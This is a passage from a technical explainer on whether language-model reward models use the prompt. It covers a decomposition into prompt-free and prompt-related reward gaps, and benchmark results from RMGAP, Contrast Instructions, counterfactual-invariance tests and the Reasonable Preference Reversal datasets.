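The left side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as Δ_free rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. It lies between the smallest and largest reward gaps. When Δ_free equals the smallest gap, every term inside σ is zero or positive, so the average is at least 1/2. When Δ_free equals the largest gap, the average is at most 1/2.

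A binary search finds the solution by repeatedly halving this interval:

1. Sample some prompts and compute the reward gap between y1 and y2 under each.
2. Try the midpoint of the interval as Δ_free and compute the weighted average of σ(Δ − Δ_free).
3. If the average is above 1/2, the trial value is too low, so keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

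Each halving can reuse the same reward gaps, so most of the cost lies in scoring two responses under every sampled prompt.

The weights P(x | y1, y2) are harder to obtain, because we can't easily sample the prompts that might have led to a given pair of responses. Mao and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(x | y1, y2) = P(x) P(y1, y2 | x) / P(y1, y2).

They use importance sampling, drawing prompts from the overall distribution P(x) and weighting each one by P(y1, y2 | x), the probability of these two responses given that prompt. The denominator in Bayes' rule, P(y1, y2), is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when we scale the weights to add up to 1. If a known language model π wrote the two responses independently, P(y1, y2 | x) is π(y1 | x) π(y2 | x), which we can compute from the model's token probabilities. If people or unknown models wrote them, we have to approximate this probability.

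The weights don't depend on the reward model, so Mao and colleagues compute them once per dataset. Δ_free changes with the reward model, so their training method, which gives priority to records with a small Δ_free, keeps recalculating it. The decomposition needs no additional reward model, but it needs response probabilities or a substitute for them.

### Worked examples

In the running example, the reward gap is 3 under x1 and −1 under x2. With equal weights, the rule is

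½ σ(3 − Δ_free) + ½ σ(−1 − Δ_free) = ½.

The solution is Δ_free = 1. This leaves prompt-related gaps of +2 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, averaging 1/2. With two equally weighted prompts, Δ_free is always the ordinary average of the two total reward gaps.

Another natural definition chooses the prompt-free gap whose sigmoid equals the model's average preference probability. The two definitions always agree on which response the model prefers when the prompt is unknown, but usually not on the size of the gap. Here the model prefers the one-sentence answer with an average probability of 0.61, so the second definition gives a prompt-free gap of 0.45, since σ(0.45) = 0.61. The prompt-related gaps would then be 2.55 and −1.45. Their probabilities would average 0.56, so Δ_rel would still contain some general preference for the one-sentence answer.

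Now suppose there are three equally likely prompts, with gaps of 3, 3 and −1. The search starts with the interval from −1 to 3:

| Trial Δ_free | σ(Δ − Δ_free) under the three prompts | Average | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.627 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.05 | 0.503 | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.03 | 0.425 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.04 | 0.465 | 2 to 2.25 |

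The search converges on 2.02, compared with an average gap of 1.67. The prompt-related gaps are 0.98, 0.98 and −3.02. They add up to −1.06 rather than zero because the rule balances the probabilities, not the gaps.

Δ_free differs from the average because the logistic function flattens out. Once a gap is far from Δ_free, moving it further away has almost no effect. Despite the prompts in which y1 leads by a million, the rule gives Δ_free = −0.998, which correctly reflects the usual preference for y2.

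The same flattening makes the split depend on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply the three gaps by 10, to 30, 30 and −10, their average grows tenfold, to 16.7, but Δ_free grows more than fourteenfold, from 2.02 to 28.9. Δ_free is close to the average when the gaps are close together, and moves toward the value that most of the prompts give as the gaps spread apart. Training tends to widen reward gaps, so Δ_free can grow faster than the gaps even if the model's relative preferences stay the same.

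To check that Δ_free captures a preference unrelated to the prompt, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time and trained a reward model on it in the ordinary way. Δ_free rose quickly for pairs in which the longer response won and fell for pairs in which the shorter one won, as we would expect if the model were learning to prefer longer responses. This supports the direction of the estimates but doesn't test their size, since nobody knows the true prompt-free gap.

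### When only one prompt could explain the responses

The prompt weights have a large effect on the result. Keep the gaps of 3 under x1 and −1 under x2, but suppose that x1 is increasingly likely to be the prompt behind the two answers:

| Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Δ_free | Δ_rel under x1 | Δ_rel under x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.21 | −3.79 |
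| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 0.02 | −3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | −4.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. In the last two rows, almost all of the gap under x1 counts as prompt-free, even though the model reverses its preference under x2 and so clearly uses the instruction in the prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free reward depends on both the reward model and the data distribution. We therefore can't tell from Δ_free alone whether a model ignores the prompt. Δ_free may be large because the preference is the same under every prompt, or because only one prompt has any weight.

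Real responses can easily produce such lopsided weights. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If another prompt makes each token 10% less likely, the joint probability of two 100-token responses is multiplied by 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one billionth. Nearly all the weight then goes to the original prompt if it is in the sample, and otherwise to whichever sampled prompt fits the responses best, even if the fit is poor.

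One way to detect this problem is to compute the effective number of prompts, 1/Σw², from the scaled weights w. It is 2 when two prompts share the weight equally, 1.22 when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. When it is close to 1, Δ_free is approximately the reward gap under a single prompt.

Giving every sampled prompt the same weight would avoid this concentration, but most prompts in a large dataset have nothing to do with the responses. If the prompt asks for a chili recipe, the reward gap between two explanations of the sky is not a meaningful preference, and a few hundred such gaps would outweigh the meaningful ones. The method works best when several prompts could plausibly have led to the same responses, such as one question with different instructions about length or audience. Ordinary preference data may contain few groups of prompts like this.

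Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much a response reveals about its prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, they trained a small network, called a decoder, to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. They reasoned that whatever the four responses to a prompt share reflects the prompt's intent, while differences in style average out.

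A test of the decoder used 300 preference pairs. GPT-4o mini rewrote each chosen response in a different style while preserving its facts. In 87.7% of cases, the decoder reconstructed the prompt more accurately from the original than from the rewrite. It did no better than chance at telling the chosen response from the rejected one. Both responses in a pair therefore seem to identify the prompt about equally well, as we would expect if both answer it. But the test doesn't measure how many other prompts would fit the same responses, which determines the weights.

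The reconstruction error offers another way to measure the prompt's influence, because a low error means that the response fits the prompt. This method requires no sample of other prompts, but people don't always prefer the response that fits better. Lu and colleagues note that a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic next to a dangerous answer that responds directly. They therefore ignore the score when it disagrees too strongly with the human label.

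### Prompt-free gaps that do not add up

If each response had a prompt-free reward r2(y), the prompt-free gap between y1 and y3 would equal the gap between y1 and y2 plus the gap between y2 and y3. The working rule doesn't guarantee this. Take three responses under three equally likely prompts, a, b and c:

| Pair | Gap under a | Gap under b | Gap under c | Average gap | Δ_free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
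| y1 and y2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1.67 | 2.02 |
| y2 and y3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 2.02 |
| y1 and y3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.98 |

Under each prompt, the reward gap between y1 and y3 equals the gap between y1 and y2 plus the gap between y2 and y3, and the same is true of the average gaps. But the first two values of Δ_free add up to 4.04, while the rule gives 2.98 for y1 and y3, so no choice of r2(y1), r2(y2) and r2(y3) can produce all three values.

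This reveals a gap in the proof of Theorem 2. The theorem states that a prompt-free reward exists, but the proof solves for Δ_free one pair at a time without showing that the resulting values are differences between rewards of individual responses. When every response appears in only one pair, we can construct such rewards by setting r2(y2) to zero and r2(y1) to Δ_free. The gap matters when pairs form a loop, as they do whenever annotators rank three or more responses to a prompt. Theorem 1 is unaffected because its proof requires only that Δ_free be the same under every prompt.

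If the weights differ from pair to pair, even the average gaps may not be additive: the gap between y1 and y2 plus the gap between y2 and y3 may not equal the gap between y1 and y3. The weights are likely to differ in practice, because the prompts that could have led to y1 and y2 are not necessarily the ones that could have led to y2 and y3.

A standard technique can turn inconsistent gaps into a single score per response. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) divides any set of pairwise gaps into a part explained by one score per item and a cyclic remainder. The scores minimize the sum of squared differences between the actual gaps and the gaps the scores imply. The remainder consists of inconsistencies around loops of items, and the larger it is, the less reliable the ranking.

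In the example, the sum around the loop is 2.02 + 2.02 − 2.98 = 1.07 (before rounding). The method spreads this error equally over the three pairs, which changes each gap by 0.36. The corrected gaps are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.33, so the responses can have prompt-free rewards of 1.67, 0 and −1.67. These gaps equal the averages because the example is symmetrical. The remainder accounts for about 2% of the sum of the squared gaps, so a single scale fits well here.

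With the correction, the balance is only approximate. For a prompt-free gap of 1.67 between y1 and y2, the average of σ(Δ_rel) over the three prompts is 0.55 instead of 0.50. In general, we can't both give each response a single prompt-free reward and balance every pair exactly.

Jiang and colleagues point out that loops aren't necessarily errors, because people's preferences can be cyclic. In this example, though, the reward model is transitive under each prompt, and the loop comes entirely from applying the logistic function separately to each pair.

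### The additive form

Mao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is its additive form, r = r1 + r2. This form may not suit every reward model and dataset, and where it doesn't, the estimated parts won't match the true ones, so they don't use the prompt-related reward as a score.

We can write any reward in this form, but the two parts may not correspond to anything in how the reward works. For example, suppose the reward is quality multiplied by relevance, so good writing counts only if the response is relevant. Response y1 has a quality of 4 and y2 a quality of 1. Both are fully relevant to one prompt and irrelevant to another, so the reward gaps are 3 and 0. If the prompts are weighted equally, Δ_free is 1.5, and Δ_rel is +1.5 for the first prompt and −1.5 for the second. Both responses earn zero on the second prompt, but the negative Δ_rel suggests that this prompt favors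 y2. Δ_free is also misleading, because the difference in quality changes the reward by either 3 or 0.

Lu and colleagues also make an additive assumption, but about the numerical representation of the response instead of the reward. They assume this representation is the sum of two independent parts, one that comes from the prompt's intent and one that comes from unrelated features such as verbosity. The parts would not be independent if, say, requests for detail led to wordier answers, because verbosity would then carry information about the intent.

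Another reason not to use Δ_rel alone as a score is that it leaves out differences in quality that hold under every prompt. If y1 is clear and y2 is gibberish, y1 may lead by 5 under every prompt. Δ_free is then 5 and Δ_rel is zero, so a score based on Δ_rel would rate the two responses equally. Mao and colleagues describe a large prompt-free gap as prejudice, which is reasonable if the gap comes from length but not if it comes from accuracy or clarity. The decomposition can't distinguish these cases, because all of these preferences hold whatever the prompt.

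Mao and colleagues reply that their training method can still help in a similar way when the additive form doesn't hold. This is plausible because the method uses Δ_free only to decide which records to train on first. It doesn't change the labels or the loss, so a rough ordering may be enough. The same defence applies when gaps fail to add up, since the method handles each record separately. The defence is weaker when one prompt has nearly all the weight. Δ_free is then almost equal to the total reward gap, so the method mostly selects records with a small total gap, whether or not the prompt causes it.

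## Tests of whether reward models use the prompt

The simplest test keeps two responses fixed and replaces the prompt. Mao and colleagues tried this on QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with high benchmark scores. They took response pairs from two datasets in the model's training data and computed the reward gap between the two responses, first under the original prompt and then under other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, even though most of the random prompts had nothing to do with either response and a preference that depended on the prompt should have weakened or disappeared.

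Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses. They think this does no harm during training but leads to wrong preferences when the model scores new combinations of prompt and response.

### Whether a stable gap is an error

People might behave in much the same way. Suppose someone is shown a request for a chili recipe and two explanations of why the sky is blue, one clear and one garbled. Neither is useful, but if the person has to choose, they will probably pick the clear one. Both responses fit the request equally badly, so the only difference between them is the prompt-free gap, which a good reward model should preserve.

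Two pairs of responses can have the same gap of 3 for different reasons. In the first pair, the chosen response is better written, and the whole gap is prompt-free. In the second pair, the running example, the one-sentence answer leads the detailed answer by 3 under x1, but only 1 point of that lead is prompt-free and the other 2 come from the request for one sentence. Under the chili prompt, a good model's gaps should be about 3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. If both gaps stay at 3, the model has scored the first pair correctly but has wrongly kept the 2 points in the second pair that came from the request for one sentence.

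We would need people's preferences under the swapped prompts to tell these cases apart, and Mao and colleagues did not collect them. Their result is therefore weak evidence that QRM-Llama3-8B ignores the prompt, because we would see the same result if the annotators of these datasets had mostly preferred qualities that make a response better under any prompt.

Averaging can also hide some use of the prompt. A pair with gaps of 7, 3 and −1 under three random prompts still has an average gap of 3, even though the preference reverses under the third. The model had already trained on these pairs, so the test gives little evidence about how it judges new responses. The test is also unsuitable for DPO models because, as Mao and colleagues warn, the implicit reward can be very unstable when a response doesn't belong to its prompt.

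### Removing or changing the question

Mathematics offers a clearer standard, since a correct solution to one problem is usually wrong for another. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not from preferences, and their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Xu and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and either removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones.

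In tests of the smallest model, removing the question changed the scores least, replacing it changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question. The small effect of removing the question fits this conclusion, but the other results are evidence against it, because a model that ignored the question would give the same scores in all three conditions. A good model should give lower scores when the numbers are changed, because the solution no longer answers the question. However, the experiment measured only the size of each change, not its direction. Removing the question may have little effect even on a good model, which can often infer the question from a worked solution.

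Xu and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions. The solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the two Skywork reward models and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for the other two. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four sets of problems:

| Reward model | Single solution, no selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question replaced |
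|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed, the reward models kept between 61% and 89% of the improvement from selection. When it was replaced with the wrong question, three of the four lost all of the improvement. A model that uses the question should lose it, because every solution is wrong for the new question and none deserves a higher score. Deleting the prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses it, and supplying a different prompt is more informative if we know how the ranking should change.

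These results don't carry over directly to models trained on preferences. A label of "correct" or "incorrect" depends on the question almost by definition, whereas a model can often use the quality of the writing to predict which of two chat responses people will prefer.

### Similar prompts with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test for preference-trained models in which the right ranking is known. Each item in their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, has two similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM, along with the response people preferred for each. The items come from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the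 prompts' meaning and kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the prompts were close but not equivalent.

The benchmark has two measures. For response consistency, the prompt stays fixed and the response varies: under the question about RAM, "Random Access Memory" should score higher than "Read-Only Memory". For instruction consistency, the response stays fixed and the prompt varies: "Random Access Memory" should score higher under the question about RAM than under the question about ROM. These are the average results, in percent:

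| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA-7B reward models, one per dataset | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-7B reward model, all four datasets | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| One per dataset, with both proposed fixes | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The human scores are rough estimates because they come from a majority vote among three of the paper's authors on 100 items. Even so, the almost 30-point difference in response consistency is strong evidence that these reward models made little use of the prompt.

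The low instruction consistency is harder to interpret because the metric compares scores across prompts, where the arbitrary per-prompt offsets don't cancel. A model could therefore score 50% on instruction consistency and still make no mistakes in best-of-N selection.

Shen and colleagues proposed two fixes that don't increase the computation used in training. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training example and replaces some words in the responses with synonyms. It then replaces the original with one copy that lies at the edge of the group in a two-dimensional map of their meanings. When scoring a new prompt-response pair, RewardFusion finds training examples that closely resemble it and averages their scores with the pair's own score, giving more weight to closer matches. Together the fixes raised response consistency by 3.7 points and instruction consistency by 4.7. Such small gains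 are unsurprising, since ConvexDA rewords only the responses and so adds no training signal to use the prompt.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a more consistent reward model leads to a better chatbot. They trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, one using a standard reward model and the other using a reward model trained on examples in the format of Contrast Instructions. People compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions, and Shen and colleagues report that the more consistent reward model produced the more useful chatbot. This supports training on contrasting prompts, but it is not evidence for ConvexDA or RewardFusion, because the comparison used neither.

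All of these results come from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, so they are a poor guide to current reward models.

### RMGAP

*RMGAP* covers newer models and removes the ambiguity in the random-prompt test. Each of the four responses in an item is correct for the prompt tailored to it and wrong for the other three, so favoring the better-written response regardless of prompt does not improve a model's score.

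The benchmark has 1,097 items: 397 for chat, 253 for writing, 225 for reasoning and 222 for safety. Language models wrote the four responses to an ordinary question in contrasting styles. Each style has a setting from 1 to 5 on each of five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Any two styles in an item differ by at least 8 steps in total. The two definitions of armed robbery mentioned earlier, one terse and formal and the other chatty, differ by 17 steps: 4 each in formality, conciseness and objectivity, 3 in structural coherence and 2 in technicality.

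A language model then read all four responses and wrote a prompt for each one, describing a realistic need that this response meets best, under instructions not to name the style outright. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 12 prompts per item and 13,164 overall. Two other language models rated the responses and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and items with low ratings were left out. Automatic checks confirmed that the mathematical answers and the code were correct, so the responses in those items differ in style but not in accuracy. People inspected a random 20% of the items.

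There are three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the intended response scores higher than one of the others.
- Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts for which the intended response scores highest.
- Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which a prompt and its two paraphrases all give exactly the same order of the four responses.

A model that ignores the prompt would score only 50% on pairwise accuracy and 25% on best-of-four accuracy, but 100% on ranking consistency, because its ranking never changes. High consistency is therefore good only if the model is also accurate.

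#### Results by type of model

The study tested 24 configurations of three types. Eight were scalar reward models, the standard design, which outputs a single number. Fourteen were generative, meaning an ordinary language model judged the responses by one of four methods. Two were DPO models, whose implicit rewards served as scores. The table below shows pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the configurations, with best-of-four accuracy in the last column.

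| Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (scalar) | 65.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (generative, ranks all four) | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative, yes or no) | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 43.8 |
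| Qwen2.5-7B (generative, token probabilities) | 60.8 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (generative, marks out of 10) | 63.6 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 56.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 31.1 |

The best models are well above the prompt-blind baseline, but they choose the wrong response for about half of the prompts. Pairwise accuracy also limits how often a model can get a complete reversal right, which requires it to prefer the intended response under both prompts when given two responses and their tailored prompts. A model with 70% pairwise accuracy does this for between 40% and 70% of such pairs. The range is 11% to 55% for the Tulu DPO model, and the figure is zero for a prompt-blind model.

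The two Tulu models share a base model, and the scalar version is 7 points more accurate than the DPO version. The warning about unstable implicit rewards may apply here, since all four responses were written for the original question, not the tailored prompts. The two DPO models ranked the responses consistently in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the best scalar model (58%), even though their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Part of that consistency probably arises because the prompt has little effect on their scores.

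Among the generative methods, asking the model whether a response is good and using the probability of "yes" worked well even with a small model. A model 30 times larger that ranked all four responses at once was only 3 points more accurate. The ranking method was also inconsistent. Qwen3-235B gave the same order for all three wordings of the prompt in 16% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in under 2%. *RMGAP* attributes this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in a single step. But the experiment shuffled the four responses each time, so some of the changes may come from the responses' positions rather than the prompt's wording.

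Scoring responses out of 10 gave the lowest accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 30% with this method, below the 50% that a model would get if it ignored the prompt. Whole-number scores often tie, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the model prefers the wrong style.

#### Results by domain

Scalar and DPO models generally did worst on reasoning, and generative models on writing. *RMGAP* suggests that reasoning responses are harder to tell apart because derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. That can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-235B scored almost as well on reasoning as on chat when it ranked all four responses together. Seeing the responses side by side may make small differences in style easier to notice. *RMGAP* suggests that writing is difficult because the responses are long, averaging 1,454 tokens,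 nearly twice as many as in chat.

#### What the scores leave open

A response counts as correct in this benchmark because a language model wrote the prompt for it, and there is no human score for comparison. People scored about 82% on Contrast Instructions, where the differences were mostly factual, and they might agree less often about style. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it seems.

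The tailored prompts may also be easier for a reward model to use than real ones. They average 131 to 219 tokens, depending on the domain, and describe the user's needs at length, so a model that does well on them could still miss a brief hint. The five scales also leave out the user's background and circumstances, which the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets of Pitis and colleagues include. The study did not train any language models with the reward models it tested, so it is unknown how much a higher score would improve a chatbot.

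### When the prompt should make no difference

A reward model can also respond to a detail that it should ignore. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. Using a policy developed with domain experts, a language model labelled 1,737 of the pairs as invariant, meaning that both prompts should receive the same advice in the same tone. For example, a request for cooking instructions is invariant, but a request for notable female or male filmmakers is not.

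Demir and colleagues had a small language model write 16 responses to each invariant prompt, then scored each response under both prompts in the pair. They kept only responses without demographic words that would need changing, so the response text was identical under both prompts. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy on *RMGAP*.

A good model should give a response the same score under both prompts, apart from an arbitrary offset. In fact, the same response scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and higher under the male prompt in 74%. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the response was written for:

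| Difference in score | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the black or female prompt | Constant shift | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus black prompt | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant shift, which favours white and male prompts regardless of the response, is the average of the two differences. The own-prompt bonus, which favours the prompt the response was written for, is half the distance between the two differences.

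#### Why only the bonus affects GRPO

The constant shift acts as a prompt offset, so it cancels in GRPO. The own-prompt bonus is an interaction between prompt and response, so it can change how responses rank. Moving from the black prompt to the white prompt raises the score of a response written for the white prompt by 0.33 and that of a response written for the black prompt by 0.15. The gap between them therefore changes by 0.18, twice the bonus. If the two responses are otherwise equally good, each leads by 0.09 under its own prompt, which is a preference reversal that should not happen.

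A lead of 0.09 corresponds to a preference of only 52% to 48%. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group, which can magnify small differences. Suppose four responses are equally good, but two are tailored to the demographic group in the prompt. Scores of 1, 1, 1.09 and 1.09 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 would. In practice, responses also differ in quality, which widens the spread and reduces the effect of tailoring on the advantages. Tailoring also has no effect on the advantages if all the responses are equally tailored.

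Scores for individual responses changed by more than the averages in the table show. A typical score moved up or down by 0.51 when the race in the prompt changed and by 0.44 when the gender changed. Some of this variation may be an offset that differs from one pair of prompts to the next, which would be harmless to GRPO. The rest would affect training in the same way as the bonus.

Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train a language model with GRPO. The reward model scored the language model's responses as more helpful after training, but it also increasingly preferred the responses written for the group named in the prompt. The trained language model also had a larger demographic gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, than models trained with any of four remedies.

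For open-ended answers, the most successful remedy scores the responses to both prompts under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". This cancels the constant shift, and training then narrows the remaining difference between the average scores. Three language models judged the resulting answers the most even-handed. All four remedies slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

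## Training data and sampling that make the prompt matter

A reward model can fit ordinary preference data almost perfectly without using the prompts, so developers who want the prompt to matter have to change the data or how they train on it. They can add records in which the preference reverses when the prompt changes, mix responses from different prompts, or choose which existing records to train on at each training step.

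### Training on reversed pairs

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the same two responses under two prompts with opposite labels. A model that ignores the prompt can't get its average loss on such records below log 2, so a model has to use the prompt to fit them. The Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets of Pitis and colleagues consist entirely of such cases. Each item has a short prompt, two responses and two contexts, and each context makes a different response the better one. Combining the short prompt with each context in turn gives the two prompts, x1 and x2.

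Each context is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion is a sentence about what matters in the answer. For the essay on pineapple pizza, what matters is verified nutritional and historical facts under one criterion and the effect on the food industry under the other. A scenario describes the user's situation, such as the nutrition class or the business competition, and the model has to infer what matters.

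#### How the items were made and checked

GPT-4 Turbo wrote and filtered the data in five steps:

1. Pitis and colleagues took the prompts from UltraFeedback and removed those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories of preference, such as factual accuracy or humor, from a list of 40. It wrote two specific criteria from different categories and two good responses, each better by one criterion.
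3. GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed each item and rejected it unless both preferences were clear, both criteria were reasonable and both responses were of high quality. About 32,000 items remained.
4. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it.
5. After another review, Pitis and colleagues dropped the whole item if either side had failed. This left 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

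Each item yields two records, for a total of over 20,000 with each kind of context. The instructions ruled out superficial criteria, such as level of detail, and pairs of directly opposite criteria. These rules prevent a model from succeeding by learning one simple trade-off, such as long versus short.

The researchers who built the datasets also judged 100 records of each kind without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible, though people outside the project might agree less often. Agreement was high partly because the datasets were designed to avoid ambiguous items, so the right answer is fairly easy to find given the context.

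#### How existing models scored

Without a context, all nine models in the study scored between 49% and 52%, as they should, because the short prompt doesn't favor either response. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of them with the context. Multifaceted Bench is a dataset from another research group, in which the preferred response also depends on added instructions.

| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
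|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning on RPR | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |

The scores from UltraRM and Mistral RM, two ordinary reward models, depended substantially on the prompt even before any special training. Every model did worse on scenarios, which imply what matters without stating it. GPT-4 Turbo's scores may understate its ability, because it rated each response separately from 1 to 10 and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random.

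RPR items are also a favorable case because both responses are good, so the prompt-free gap Δ_free is probably small and a modest prompt-related gap Δ_rel is enough to decide the order. Pitis and colleagues tested the opposite case by adding perverse criteria to two ordinary datasets. One criterion required ratings unrelated to the response, so a model that followed it would agree with the original preferences half the time. Mistral RM still agreed with 81% of them on Preference Bench, a set of synthetic comparisons, and 67% on Chatbot Arena, a set of real users' choices. Another criterion required high ratings for bad responses, which should have brought agreement far below 50%. Mistral RM's agreement was 51% and 65%, so it often favored the generally better response even when the context called for the worse one.

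#### What fine-tuning gained

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 records. From each RPR training item, they took one side at random with its criterion and one side at random with its scenario. They added 13,333 ordinary UltraFeedback records with a vague context such as "Overall quality". Because the sides were chosen at random, no general quality of a response could predict the winner in the RPR records. If the two draws were independent, about half of the 10,167 response pairs appeared with opposite labels, once with a criterion and once with a scenario.

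Accuracy on scenarios rose from 74.9% to 96.2%, and the fine-tuned model slightly exceeded the human agreement rate on both versions. Because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test items, part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to its output. The 11-point rise on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned to use contexts in general. A smaller reward model, Gemma 2B, also gained more on scenarios (25 points) than on Multifaceted Bench (8 points).

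When a perverse criterion asked for unrelated ratings, the fine-tuned model agreed with the original preferences 54% of the time on both datasets, close to the ideal 50%. When the criterion favored bad responses, agreement fell to 29% on Preference Bench but only to 52% on Chatbot Arena, so a strong prompt-free preference could still override the context.

The model made these gains without losing its ability to rank responses to ordinary prompts. Without added context, its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench and fell by less than half a point on Chatbot Arena.

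Another experiment compared training data with and without reversals. The Preference Collection supplies a criterion with each record, but its criteria rarely change which response is better. The Multifaceted Collection has several sets of instructions for the same prompt, so its preferences can reverse. The table shows Mistral RM's accuracy with context after training on different mixtures. An asterisk marks a test that resembles part of the training data.

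| Further training data | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Preference Collection | 79.8 | 64.1 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection and UltraFeedback | 86.1 | 84.7* | 86.2 | 88.3 |
| RPR and UltraFeedback | 96.2* | 78.7 | 87.1 | 90.9 |

Training on criteria that seldom change the answer improved accuracy on RPR scenarios by only 5 points and reduced it on Multifaceted Bench. Adding the Multifaceted Collection improved accuracy on RPR scenarios by another 6 points, though the mixture contained no RPR data. Training examples in which the context decides the preference therefore seem to teach a model to use context. RewardBench scores barely differ between the mixtures, so RewardBench is a poor measure of this ability. The Chatbot Arena scores call for some caution because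 GPT-4 wrote those contexts after seeing which response the user preferred, so the scores measure how well a model interprets a revealing hint rather than how well it predicts a preference.

A context can also describe a user rather than a task. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test items as five imaginary users would, based on a written profile of each. The fine-tuned model matched 80% of these labels when given the profile and 53% without it. The original Mistral RM matched 71% with the profile. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from a user's choices, the fine-tuned model matched 64% of the labels with 2 choices and 76% with 32. A few dozen choices can therefore replace much of a missing profile, at least for users whose preferences a language model invented.

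### Mixing responses across prompts

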